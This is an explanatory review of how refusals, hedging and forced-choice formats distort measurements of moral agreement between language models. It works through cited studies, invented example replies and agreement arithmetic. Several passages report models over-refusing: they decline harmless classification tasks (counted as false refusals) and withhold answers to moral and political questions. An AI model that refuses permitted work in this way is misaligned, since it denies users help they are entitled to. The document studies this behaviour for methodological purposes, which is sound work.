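# Refusals, Hedging and Forced Choice in Measuring Moral Disagreement Between Language Models

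## Moral agreement between models and the kinds of non-answer

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will judge many moral questions, and their judgements differ. Researchers measure how far models disagree by giving them the same moral dilemmas and comparing the replies. The results interest people who ask chatbots for advice about family or work, and institutions that use models in ethics consultations or content moderation, because choosing a model may mean choosing a moral outlook. But models often give no judgement. They decline the question, discuss it without taking a side, or choose an option only because the format requires one. How researchers treat these cases changes how much disagreement they report.

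### How a study works

Researchers first assemble a set of dilemmas and choose the models, which may come from different companies or be successive versions of one model. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 75 model configurations, including three releases of DeepSeek. The researchers then put each dilemma to each model many times, because a model's output is partly random and its answer may change between runs. They record the verdict, or moral judgement, from each reply. Finally, they calculate the pairwise agreement between models, which is the share of dilemmas on which two models give the same verdict.

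In *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) gave 16 models 14 dilemmas from medicine, finance, war and other fields, such as whether a repairman who cannot pay for his daughter's surgery should rob a store. Each model had to agree or disagree with a proposal, which came in four wordings. The main experiment planned 30 runs per combination, for a total of 26,880 replies. Pairs of models agreed 73 per cent of the time when the proposal said that someone should do the act, and 59 per cent when it said that they should not. The models and dilemmas were the same in both cases, so the 14-point drop comes from the wording, which means that an agreement figure depends on how the researchers asked as well as on the models.

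Repeated runs also show how consistent a model's answers are. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence*, a summary of the literature, reports that Sachdeva and van Nuenen gave seven models more than 10,000 personal conflicts from Reddit. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, Claude's repeated answers scored 0.89, GPT-4's 0.85 and Llama 2's only 0.37. Agreement between different models ranged from −0.64 to 0.34. Random variation therefore explains little of the disagreement between Claude and GPT-4, but it may explain a good part of Llama 2's disagreement with other models.

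### Why non-answers are a confound

The agreement figure depends on the models' moral leanings, which the researcher wants to study, but also on each model's coverage, the share of dilemmas on which it gives a verdict. Coverage is therefore a confound, a second cause that affects the same measurement.

Two models might be such that they would judge every dilemma alike, but one declines far more often. If researchers count a missing verdict as a mismatch, the models appear to disagree morally when they differ only in how often they decline. Two other models might have opposite leanings on assisted dying and torture, but both decline exactly those questions. If researchers drop the dilemmas without verdicts, only the easy ones remain and the models appear to agree. Counting a double refusal as a match creates the same false impression.

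Models can differ greatly in how often they give a usable answer. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports how often 11 models failed to give one to the same moral questions. On a set of yes/no questions in their direct form, Gemma-2-9B-IT, a small model from Google, gave no usable answer 99.2 per cent of the time, and no other model exceeded 0.4 per cent. Any agreement figure between Gemma and another model on these questions would therefore rest on fewer than one in a hundred of Gemma's replies. On two-option dilemmas, Gemma's rate fell to 12.4 per cent, while Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had answered practically all the yes/no questions, reached 17 per cent. The paper counts refusals and unreadable replies together, so its figures don't show whether Gemma was declining to answer or failing to follow the format.

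In other studies, few answers are missing. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that refused and invalid answers are below 5 per cent for most models, with the older Llama-2-7B-Chat a clear outlier, and *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* (2026) excludes fewer than 2 per cent. A low average is less reassuring if the missing answers are concentrated in the hardest dilemmas or come almost entirely from one model.

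A missing verdict may also have nothing to do with the model's own judgement. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, gave 12 models requests that set one value against another and looked for those on which the replies diverged. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, both from the same company, diverged on biological topics mainly because Opus 4 ran behind an additional safety filter, which blocked requests such as one for a study plan in synthetic biology. That divergence is therefore poor evidence that the two models have different values.

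### Seven replies to one dilemma

Elkins and Chun illustrate their method with a hospital that must decide whether to override a patient's refusal of treatment. The table gives an invented example of each kind of reply a researcher may get.

| Kind of reply | Invented reply | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| Clear verdict | "The hospital should respect her refusal." | Verdict: do not override |
| Hedged verdict | "This is a painful case and I may be wrong, but I think the hospital should respect her refusal." | Verdict: do not override, with a hedge |
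| Both permissible | "The hospital would do no wrong either way. It may treat her, and it may let her refuse." | Verdict: both permissible |
| Conditional verdict | "If she understands what refusing means, the hospital must respect her choice. If she is delirious, it should treat her." | A verdict on each of two cases |
| Non-verdict | "Her autonomy and the duty to save life pull in different directions here, and ethicists have long debated such cases." | Non-answer |
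| Refusal | "I can't help with decisions about medical treatment. Please speak to the hospital's ethics committee." | Non-answer |
| Format failure | (Required reply: A or B.) "Considering the patient's wishes, the" | Non-answer |

A verdict is a moral judgement on the dilemma, given in a form researchers can record. A non-answer is any response without a verdict. It can be a refusal, which declines to address the question; a non-verdict, which discusses the dilemma without committing to a judgement; or a format failure, which can't be read in the required format, regardless of its content.

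A hedge is a caveat or an expression of uncertainty, and it does not cancel a verdict. The hedged reply in the table still sides with the patient. A researcher who counts such replies as non-answers will understate the coverage of every model that hedges often. Abstention, by contrast, means deliberately withholding a verdict, either in words or by choosing an option that the researchers provide for the purpose. *Literary Narrative as Moral Probe* (2026) has a category for replies that acknowledge that a question is hard and do not pretend to be certain, and treats it as the most valuable of its five kinds of non-engagement.

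"Both are permissible" makes a claim that other answers contradict, though it picks no option and is easy to mistake for fence-sitting. If the hospital may do either, then overriding the refusal is neither wrong nor required, and a model that calls it wrong disagrees. The non-verdict in the table contradicts no one, because someone who thinks the hospital must treat the patient could accept it, and so could someone who thinks it must not. The two kinds of reply can be distinguished by which answers they exclude. "Reasonable people disagree about this" excludes none, so it is a non-verdict, even though it sounds like "both are permissible".

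Two-option formats leave no way to answer that an act is permissible but not required. As Elkins and Chun point out, "the hospital should override the refusal" and "the hospital should not override the refusal" are contraries, so they cannot both be true, but they can both be false. Someone who finds either course permissible will reject both sentences, and a study that expects opposite answers will score this coherent view as inconsistent. In their data, human coders found the judgement "permissible but not required" in only one of 198 replies. But those replies all came from a format that demanded "agree" or "disagree", so the count is weak evidence of how often models would offer that judgement unprompted.

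Researchers discard similar verdicts when people give them. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) uses data from a Reddit forum whose members judge one another's conflicts. Members can say that the poster is in the wrong, the poster is not in the wrong, everyone is at fault, no one is at fault, or the post gives too little information. The study kept only the first two. It reports that they make up 98.6 per cent of all judgements, but the separate shares it gives, 63 and 27 per cent, add up to 90. "No one is at fault" is also a verdict, but the study drops it along with "too little information", as if it were a non-answer.

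A conditional reply may also be a verdict. The hospital dilemma doesn't state whether the patient understands what will happen if she refuses, and the right answer may depend on that. A reply that her choice should be respected if she understands it, but that she should be treated if she is delirious, gives a verdict on each of two more specific cases, and another model can agree or disagree on each. If the text did state that she was lucid, the researcher could take the verdict directly from the reply. Since it doesn't, the researcher can record the condition or put both versions to every model. However, "It depends on your values" specifies no case and leaves nothing to compare, so it should be counted as a non-verdict.

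Refusals are harder to distinguish from non-verdicts, because many replies apologise, decline to answer and then discuss the dilemma anyway. *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), a replication of an earlier experiment, sorted the same replies under two sets of rules. The strict rules put 436 replies in the no-answer class. Under the original experiment's rules, 299 of those went into a class for "other" replies because they discussed the dilemma after apologising. The yes and no classes were identical under both sets of rules, so the ambiguity here affected only which kind of non-answer the researchers would report.

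*You Shouldn't Have Asked* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) sensibly codes replies by what they deliver rather than what they announce, since models sometimes announce a refusal and then comply. Two human coders using this scheme agreed on all 100 replies in a test set. But the requests were harmful ones, and it is easier to see whether a model has supplied forbidden instructions than whether a paragraph of moral discussion amounts to a judgement. A safety filter blocked the request in 2 per cent of cases. These blocks are also refusals, but researchers should log them separately because they reflect the provider's filter and not the model's reply.

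Format failures are the least morally interesting non-answers because they reveal nothing about a model's moral views, but they can still remove a model from a study. Elkins and Chun required replies in JSON, a structured data format, and excluded any that their software could not read. In a wider set of 27 models, Gemini-3-Pro produced usable answers on only one of the 14 dilemmas, so Elkins and Chun left it out of the analysis.

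### Three response formats and their costs

Forced choice requires the model to pick from a list of options that doesn't include abstaining. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026), for example, models had to choose A or B within three tokens (a token is a word or part of one). A choice with an opt-out adds an option such as "it depends" or, in *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), flipping a coin. Free text lets the model answer in its own words. People or another model then sort the answers into categories, which researchers call coding.

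Forced choice gives complete and comparable data, but it may record judgements that the model does not hold. Free response keeps the model's reservations, but it leaves gaps in the data and requires coding, which can introduce errors. An opt-out option keeps the replies easy to compare and lets the model abstain, but only in the researchers' wording.

Human coders read a sample of replies from Elkins and Chun's experiment, including 102 that the binary format had counted as endorsing an act. Of those 102, 39 did not endorse the act, and in 25 of the 39 the reasoning opposed it. The share across the whole experiment may be lower, because the sample deliberately included extra replies to the "should not" wordings, where such errors are more common. Free text need not leave large gaps in the data, at least with leading models, familiar dilemmas and a prompt that asks for a decision. In *Decomposing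 Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) had recent models from three companies state in free text what they would do in well-known dilemmas. Of 23,035 replies, 97.5 per cent contained a commitment that two separate judge models (models that code other models' replies) both recognised.

Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, reviewed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one had models give verdicts. The formats include binary right-or-wrong judgments, rating scales, lists of options and free text, but the conference paper doesn't give a count for each. Closed formats are easy to find in newer work. *Right or Wrong, Models Comply* requires models to choose option A or B, and *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) collects ratings of health-care decisions from 12 models. A rating scale without a way to abstain still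 forces a choice, and its midpoint is hard to interpret because it could mean that both options are permissible, that the model is uncertain or that it is avoiding the question.

Few study designs allow for clarifying questions from the model. Only three of the 69 papers test whether a model can recognize that it needs more information. Snoswell and colleagues attribute this to the usual set-up, in which the model gives a single reply to a fixed scenario. If the model asks whether a patient is lucid, for example, it gets no reply, and the researchers record a missing answer.

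## Forcing a choice between two options

If models comply with a forced choice, they all answer every dilemma, so calculating pairwise agreement only requires counting the dilemmas on which two models chose the same option.

Forcing a choice can also reveal differences that a middle option hides. *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?* (2025) tests how altruistic models are, and its pilot offered a selfish option, a generous option and a balanced one. Every model chose the balanced option every time. Pairwise agreement would have been 100 per cent, which would have hidden any difference in how far the models lean towards generosity. The main experiment dropped the balanced option and gave each model 17 binary choices, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. Even a weak leaning affects the answers to these questions, and repeated runs indicate how strong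 it is. But donating part of the money is a reasonable answer, and it may have been the models' judgement rather than a way to avoid giving one. The binary version records which extreme a model picks when that answer is unavailable.

Researchers who want to rank a model's values also need it to choose one value from each pair. Ranking ten values means comparing 45 pairs, and each answer of "equal" or "it depends" leaves a tie or a gap. *Mind the Gap* (2026) excludes neutral answers for this reason, but acknowledges that forced comparisons can hide indifference.

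Forced choice sometimes matches the intended use. A content filter has to allow or block a post, so a test with the same two outcomes measures the behaviour that matters. The result shows what the model picks under that prompt, but not whether it would hold the same position without the prompt.

A model can choose the same option almost every time and still have only a slight preference for it, or none that survives a change of format. Forcing a choice can therefore mislead even with newer models, which tend to choose more consistently. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* measures how likely models are to choose an action that breaks a rule. For older models such as Llama-2-7B-Chat, many of the probabilities lie between 0.25 and 0.75, while for GPT-5.1 and other recent models, they cluster near 0 and 1.

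### The Political Compass experiments

Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, made the criticism of forced choice that later studies build on. They used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions about economics, society, religion and sex. Respondents choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Most of the propositions are political, but some are moral, such as the claim that sex outside marriage is usually immoral. Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier papers that gave the test to language models, ten of which used prompts designed to make the model pick exactly one answer.

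The first experiment gave ten models each proposition with its four possible answers, left out the instruction to choose one, and counted how often they chose one anyway. Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four GPT models never did, and the fourth GPT model did so once. The rate for Llama 2 ranged from 6.5 per cent for the smallest version to 45.2 per cent for the middle one, and the two Mistral models reached 71.0 and 75.8 per cent. Earlier papers had tested the GPT models most often, so much of the published evidence about models' politics came from answers that the models wouldn't have given unless forced to choose.

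Two of the researchers read 100 of the unusable replies. In 95, the model stressed that it could not express an opinion. Of the 100, 63 argued for both sides, 22 argued for one side and only 6 refused to answer, so most were non-verdicts rather than refusals. Some of the 22 one-sided replies may have contained a hedged verdict that the automatic scoring missed because the reply didn't name one of the four answers.

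The second experiment applied pressure in four strengths. The mildest prompt told the model to answer only with the label. The next added that it had to pick one of the four options. The two strongest claimed that the user would otherwise lose their job, or lose their job and their grandmother. The models reacted in different ways:

- Both GPT-4 versions gave few or no usable answers under any of the prompts.
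- The GPT-3.5 versions gave usable answers at least 80.6 per cent of the time, and the older version complied more as the pressure rose.
- The Llama 2 models complied with the plain instructions but stopped answering when the prompt mentioned harmful consequences.
- One Mistral model answered every proposition under all four prompts.

Forced choice doesn't guarantee full coverage. If researchers use the same forcing prompt for all models, their choice of prompt partly determines which models stay in the comparison. A threat that makes GPT-3.5 more compliant can remove Llama 2 from the study.

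Even when models answered, small changes in wording could reverse the answer. Röttger and colleagues wrote ten versions of the opening question, asking for the model's "view", "opinion", "thoughts" and so on. They tested only Mistral 7B and GPT-3.5, which had given the most usable answers. Across the ten versions, Mistral gave contradictory answers on 14 of the 62 propositions and GPT-3.5 on 23. For example, GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its thoughts, but disagreed when asked for its view.

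In the last experiment, the same two models wrote free text about each proposition, such as a blog post. GPT-4 then classified each text as agreeing, disagreeing or neither, and its labels matched human labels in at least 99 per cent of a sample. GPT-3.5 agreed with 19 propositions under most wordings of the multiple-choice question but disagreed with them under most wordings of the writing task. Mistral did the same on 23 propositions, and neither model changed in the opposite direction on any proposition.

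The writing prompts also told the model to take a clear stance, so the reversals come from the difference between picking a label and writing an argument, not from models becoming neutral. Every reversal went from agreement to disagreement, so the labels may have encouraged "agree", or the writing task may have encouraged "disagree". The experiment can't separate these explanations.

The free answers were not a fixed standard either, since Mistral contradicted itself on 10 propositions across the writing prompts and GPT-3.5 on 13. The models also date from 2023, so the rates are weak evidence about current systems.

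A study that measures only agreement between models can miss the one-way reversals. If two models both move from "agree" to "disagree" on the same propositions, their pairwise agreement stays the same even though many of their recorded verdicts change. A stable agreement figure therefore doesn't prove that the format is harmless.

### How insistence changes the refusal rate

Forcing a choice also affects how often models refuse. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 16 small and medium-sized open models. The tasks were classification exercises, such as rating how offensive a text is, and most prompts asked how a person of a certain gender, race, religion or disability status would answer. The requests were harmless, so the researchers counted every refusal as a false refusal.

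The study used three response formats based on the Political Compass experiments. In the unforced format, the model could explain itself. In the semi-forced format, it was told to answer only with the label, and in the forced format it was also told that it had to pick one of the options. On the offensiveness task, models tended to refuse most in the unforced format. Llama 3 8B refused 54.6 per cent of unforced requests, Qwen1.5 32B 52.0 per cent and Gemma 2 9B 39.7 per cent.

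Across all three formats, these models refused only 23.5, 17.3 and 13.2 per cent of requests. Each format made up about a third of the requests, so almost all of the refusals by Qwen and Gemma must have come from the unforced prompts. A researcher who used only the stricter prompts would have concluded that these two models hardly ever refuse.

Llama 2 doesn't fit the pattern. Its 13-billion-parameter version refused 74.3 per cent of unforced requests but 87.4 per cent of requests across all formats, so it must have refused more often when the prompts were stricter. The 7-billion-parameter version did the same. Researchers therefore can't use the general trend to correct an individual model's results.

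These models date from 2023 and 2024, and the newest in the study, Llama 3.2 3B and the two Qwen2.5 models, refused at most 0.2 per cent of requests on any task. Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues also found that the choice of model and the task influenced refusals more than the wording of the prompt. They detected refusals by matching opening phrases such as "I cannot", without human checks, so they may have missed some. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless supports the general point, concluding that formats that require a letter understate how often models refuse.

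Researchers agree less about how forcing a choice affects the answers that remain. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews conflicting results. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that models' survey answers become close to random after correcting for the order and labels of the options, which suggests that the format had created apparent opinions. Kabir and colleagues found that cultural patterns became stronger without closed options, which suggests that those options had hidden them. Moore and colleagues found fairly consistent answers across multiple-choice and open questions. These results could all be right, because a forced answer combines several influences whose strength and direction can vary between models.

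### Separating a model's stance from the format

The labels of the options can influence which one a model chooses. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined an experiment that used the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must kill one of two groups. The models originally had to answer "Case 1" or "Case 2". When Oh and Demberg changed these labels to "(A)" and "(B)", the models' apparent preferences changed and often reversed.

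They also found that the original scenarios did not distribute characteristics evenly between the two labels. If young people appear under "Case 1" more often than old people, a model that favours "Case 1" will seem to favour the young. With balanced scenarios, some models chose more or less at random on several characteristics. The models, which include Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, are old, but any study that doesn't balance its options can make the same mistake.

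Huang developed a way to measure several such influences separately and used it to test ten current models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on 20 dilemmas. Varying the models' reasoning settings gave 23 configurations, and the experiment ran 1.35 million trials, each in a new conversation. In every dilemma, one option causes harm or breaks a moral rule for the greater good, and the other follows the rule. Two dilemmas about a vet triggered refusals in some models, so the main results cover the other 18.

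The method first measures the model's stance without asking for a binary answer. In separate requests, the model rates how acceptable each course of action is, with the scale and wording varied. Huang converts the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracts the average rating of the rule-following course from the average rating of the greater-good course. The result, θ, ranges from −1 to 1, where 0 is a tie and a positive value means the model rated the greater-good course as more acceptable. The ratings also varied with the wording, but far less than the binary answers did.

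Next, the model answers a yes/no question in two versions that differ by one word. One asks "Do you APPROVE" of the greater-good course, and the other "Do you OPPOSE" it. A model with a settled view should say yes to one and no to the other. Let p₊ be the probability that it sides with the greater good when "yes" is the answer that does so, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Two numbers follow:

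z = p₊ + p₋ − 1

b = p₊ − p₋

The first measures the stance, because a pull towards "yes" raises p₊ and lowers p₋, and so cancels out of the sum. The second measures the pull, because the stance cancels out of the difference. Suppose a model answers "yes" in 70 per cent of runs when asked whether it approves of the greater-good course, and in 60 per cent when asked whether it opposes it. Then p₊ is 0.7 and p₋ is 0.4, which gives a stance of 0.1 and a pull towards "yes" of 0.3. Asking only the first question would have shown a clear majority in favour, although the model is close to undecided.

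Because "yes" usually comes first, b doesn't show whether the model favours the word "yes" or whichever option is printed first. Huang therefore repeats both questions with "no or yes" in place of "yes or no". Reversing the order changes the sign of the position effect but not of the word effect, so half the difference between the two values of b is the position effect, and half their sum is the word effect.

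A model that tends to answer "yes" might favour the affirmative verdict in any vocabulary, not just the word. To test this, Huang has the model answer with "A" or "B", and varies which letter means yes, which meaning comes first and whether the question says "approve" or "oppose", giving eight combinations. Huang averages out the effects of letter and position, and calls any remaining preference for the affirmative answer verdict attachment.

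The table shows three configurations with reasoning switched off. Each effect can range from −1 to 1. Negative values mean a pull towards "no", the last option or the negative verdict.

| Configuration | Yes/no contrast | Due to the word | Due to position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
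| GPT-5.6-Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |

The two Claude models, both of which had some missing data, leaned strongly towards the word "no" and the last option but had almost no preference for a negative verdict itself. GPT-5.6-Luna had the strongest verdict attachment of all the configurations, although it would pass a test that only compared "approve" with "oppose".

Huang qualifies that last result in the supplement. In the main experiment, the two versions of the question differed only in the verb. When Huang instead asked two complete questions, each about a different course of action, Luna's verdict attachment fell to between 0.07 and 0.13 and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The effect may therefore depend on the approve/oppose wording and shouldn't be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

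All 23 configurations showed at least one format effect statistically distinguishable from zero, though Huang did not adjust for the number of tests. Reasoning reduced some effects but not all. It moved Sonnet 4.5's yes/no contrast 0.70 closer to zero. In Sonnet 4.6, the highest reasoning setting nearly eliminated the position effect but left the word effect in place.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) provides independent evidence of a bias towards "no". The study tested five models for the human tendency to agree with whatever a survey question proposes. It found that they leaned towards "no" instead, whether that meant agreeing or disagreeing. In English, replacing neutral A/B answers with yes/no increased the number of "no" answers by between 31 and 203 per cent, depending on the model. However, Sonnet 5 leaned towards "yes" in Huang's data.

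### Why near-ties are most affected

A pull towards a word or position matters little if the model strongly favours one course of action. Huang describes the relationship with a formula:

p = σ((θ ± m)/s)

Here p is the probability that the model chooses the greater-good course and θ is its stance. The parameter m is the strength of the format's pull, which adds to the stance in one version of the question and subtracts from it in the other. The parameter s describes how gradually the answers change as the stance changes. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. It is 0.5 when x is 0, steepest there, and almost flat when x is far from 0.

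The following table uses invented values, with m and s both set to 0.2.

| Stance θ | Chooses greater good, format in favour | Chooses greater good, format against | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (tie) | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 0.4 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 0.8 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

The pull is equally strong in each row. At a tie, it alone determines which option the model usually picks. At a stance of 0.8, the probability is already close to 1, so the pull can hardly change it. Consistent with this, Huang found that the model's answers to the two versions of a question were similar where it had a clear stance and diverged where it was nearly undecided.

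The format can still matter for newer models, even though they are more decisive. When s is small, a slight preference produces an almost certain answer. The smallest value in Huang's data is 0.03, for Claude Opus 5 at its highest reasoning setting. With that value and no format effect, a stance of only 0.1 leads the model to choose the greater good 97 per cent of the time. If the format pulls the other way with a strength of 0.2, the figure drops to 3 per cent. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates for Opus 5, but they show that a model can give almost the same answer on every run even when the format determines that answer. The extreme probabilities in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* are therefore not enough to show that recent models hold strong moral views.

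The choice of dilemmas matters for the same reason. A model with a clear stance on every dilemma will show almost no format effects, even if it is highly susceptible to them. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning barely reacted to the wording although it was close to a tie on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also showed small effects, but it was close to a tie on only three dilemmas, and the fitted formula suggests that two sizeable pulls in opposite directions were cancelling out. Finding no format effects on easy questions is therefore weak evidence that there are none on difficult ones.

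The formula makes the simplifying assumption that the format's effect is equally strong in both versions. The estimates of m and s depend mostly on the few dilemmas near the tie, and most of these are published dilemmas that the models may have seen in training.

### Agreement on "should" and "should not"

Format effects complicate comparisons because they don't move all models in the same way, as Elkins and Chun's experiment with 16 models shows. Pairwise agreement fell from 73 per cent for "should" to 59 per cent for "should not". Two longer wordings, which also mentioned the goal of the act, gave 69 per cent for "should" and 63 per cent for "should not".

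To compare answers across wordings, Elkins and Chun convert them to a common scale. Agreeing that the repairman should rob the store counts as endorsing the robbery, and so does disagreeing that he should not rob it. The three groups of models responded fairly similarly to the "should" proposals. The eight American commercial models endorsed the act in 25 per cent of replies, the four Chinese models in 37 per cent and the four small open models in 24 per cent. With "should not", the endorsement rate rose to 34 per cent for the American models and 77 per cent for the small models, but fell to 21 per cent for the Chinese models.

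The small models answered "disagree" about three-quarters of the time in both wordings. Their apparent support for robbery came from the conversion, which counted "disagree" with the second wording as an endorsement. Their answers look much like the word effects that Huang measured, although this experiment can't separate the effect of the word from that of its position or meaning. Of the 120 possible pairs, 48 consist of a small model and a commercial one, so the four small models probably account for a good part of the fall in agreement.

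Larger models were also affected. In the robbery dilemma, the American models endorsed the act in 40 per cent of replies to "he should rob the store" and in 98 per cent of replies to "he should not", so they mostly rejected both statements. That could be coherent if they considered the robbery permissible but not required, but human coders hardly ever found that view in the replies they read.

Two features of the experiment may have made the answers less stable. The prompt showed a proposal without asking a question or explaining what "agree" meant, and the required format made the model give its decision before its reasoning. Of the two versions of Grok 4.1, the one that reasons before answering was less than half as sensitive to the wording as the other. Sensitivity to the wording did not fall in runs at temperature zero, which reduces randomness by making a model always pick its most likely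 next word.

### How option order creates agreement and disagreement

An example shows how far the order of the options can distort an agreement figure. Two models judge 100 dilemmas. Both have a clear stance on 70 of them, and they agree on 63 of those (90 per cent). Neither model leans either way on the other 30, so each picks the first-printed option with a probability of 0.9.

If both models see the options in the same order, they agree on an undecided dilemma when both pick the first option or both pick the last, which has a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Overall agreement is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.82, or 87.6 per cent. If one model instead favours the last option just as strongly, they agree on only 18 per cent of the undecided dilemmas and 68.4 per cent overall.

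| How the options appear | Agreement on the 30 undecided dilemmas | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Same order, both models favour the first option | 82% | 87.6% |
| Same order, models favour opposite positions | 18% | 68.4% |
| Random order, drawn separately for each model | 50% | 78% |
| Random order, drawn once and shared by both models | 82% or 18%, as above | 87.6% or 68.4% |

The models' moral stances are identical in every row, yet the agreement figure varies by 19 points.

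The last row shows the easiest mistake to make, which is to shuffle the options once and send the same file of questions to every model. Both models then see the same option first on any given dilemma, so a shared preference for the first position still produces a match. The single shuffle only prevents that position from favouring one kind of action over many dilemmas. To remove the false agreement, researchers have to draw the order separately for each model, and preferably for each run.

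Some studies don't vary the order of the options. In *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (2026), option A always favoured the larger group, the younger people or those of higher status. To check for position bias, the study lowered every model's share of A answers by 5 and then by 10 percentage points, and the main rank correlation hardly changed. But subtracting the same amount from every figure can't reverse their order, so the check would have been reassuring even if the bias were serious. It also assumes that the bias is the same for every model and scenario, which Huang's results contradict.

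Opposite preferences, as in the second row, also occur in practice. In Huang's yes/no questions, both Gemini configurations favoured the first option, while the Claude models with a sizeable position effect favoured the last. With a fixed order, two such Claude models would therefore seem to agree more than they do, while one of them and a Gemini model would seem to agree less. Changing the labels sometimes reversed the preference, so it isn't a permanent feature of either family.

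The example assumes a very strong preference for one position. More generally, let a be the probability that one model picks the first option when undecided minus the probability that it picks the last, and let c be the same difference for the other model. If they see the same order, they agree on a share of the undecided dilemmas equal to

½ × (1 + a × c)

In the example, both differences are 0.8, which gives an agreement of 0.82. If both were 0.2, agreement would be 0.52, two percentage points above chance. The error is large only when both differences are large.

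Position alone rarely has that strong an effect in Huang's data, but the effects of position and word can add up. With "yes" printed before "no", the combined pull was −0.91 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and −0.74 for Claude Haiku 4.5, both without reasoning. If these averages held for dilemmas on which both models are undecided, the models would agree on about 84 per cent of them, close to the figure in the example. Randomising the order separately for each model would leave only the pull towards the word "no", and agreement would still be about 64 per cent. The researcher would also have to vary separately whether "yes" or "no" supports the action to bring agreement down to 50 per cent.

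Even then, the 78 per cent in the third row doesn't measure shared moral views, because 15 of the 78 matches are coincidences. The other 63 come from dilemmas on which the models have a stance. Randomising the order makes the coincidences unbiased, but it doesn't show which dilemmas produced them.

Asking each model every question in both orders exposes most undecided answers. In the example, an undecided model picks the same course of action in both orders only 18 per cent of the time, so one pair of replies would expose 82 per cent of its undecided answers, and repeating the pair would expose nearly all of them. The researcher could then report 90 per cent agreement on 70 dilemmas and no settled answer on the other 30. Varying the wording and the labels as well requires eight versions of each question, as in Huang's design.

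## Offering the option not to choose

Asking each question in several versions exposes answers that a model doesn't hold firmly, but it takes many runs. Adding an option such as "it depends" for the model to pick when it has no verdict takes fewer runs. Whether this works depends on why models choose the option. Survey researchers have long disagreed about the same question, because people also answer questions on which they have no opinion.

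### The survey dispute over "no opinion"

Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys*, asked Americans about laws that hardly anyone could have known about. About three in ten gave an opinion when "don't know" was not offered as an option, but far fewer did when it was. This suggests that a "don't know" option removes answers that people invent because an answer seems to be required.

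Krosnick (1991), in *Response Strategies for Coping with the Cognitive Demands of Attitude Measures in Surveys*, proposed a different explanation. Answering carefully takes effort, and some respondents settle for the first reply that seems acceptable, which he called satisficing. "No opinion" lets them avoid that effort, even if a little more thought would have produced a real opinion. Krosnick and colleagues (2002) tested both views in nine experiments. The option was most attractive to people with less education and on questions late in the survey, and leaving it out did not make the data less reliable. Both results fit satisficing better than they fit a lack of opinions.

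Training may give language models a habit of picking whichever reply looks most cautious, which would have the same effect as fatigue in people. If Schuman and Presser's view applies to models, a model should opt out mainly on dilemmas where its forced answers change with the wording, and its remaining verdicts should be more stable. If Krosnick's view applies, the model should opt out of easy dilemmas too, and the researcher would lose verdicts that it would have given consistently.

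### Ranking 16 values with and without neutral answers

*Mind the Gap* contains evidence for both views. It compares the values that 24 models endorse in the abstract with the values behind their choices in specific dilemmas. The 16 values, including truthfulness, privacy and care, come from Anthropic and OpenAI documents on how their models should behave.

In the abstract part, each model received 1,200 questions, covering every pair of values in both orders and five wordings. Each question asked which value should generally take priority. The forced version accepted only the two values as answers. The expanded version added "equal preference" and a combined option for "it depends" and "cannot decide". The researchers then ranked the values by how often each one won, counting only comparisons the model had decided.

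The other part used 3,000 dilemmas in which an AI system must take one of two actions. Each choice counted as a win for the values supporting the chosen action and a loss for those supporting the other. The researchers turned these results into a second ranking with Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. They compared the two rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the order is the same, around 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

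When neutral answers were available, models chose them in 48.2 to 100 per cent of the abstract comparisons, depending on the model. In the dilemmas, Llama 3.1 and Llama 4 still usually chose an action, while versions of Mistral-3-8B almost always chose a neutral option.

| Abstract questions | Dilemmas | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varies widely; about 0.2 for Llama-3.1-405B |
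| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama-3.1-405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The researchers attribute the rise in the second row to the removal of weak preferences. A model that is forced to choose has to pick a winner even between values it ranks about equally, and these arbitrary wins and losses can push a value up or down the list. Once the model can answer "equal" or "depends", only its clearer preferences count, and these better match its choices in the dilemmas. This is what Schuman and Presser's view predicts.

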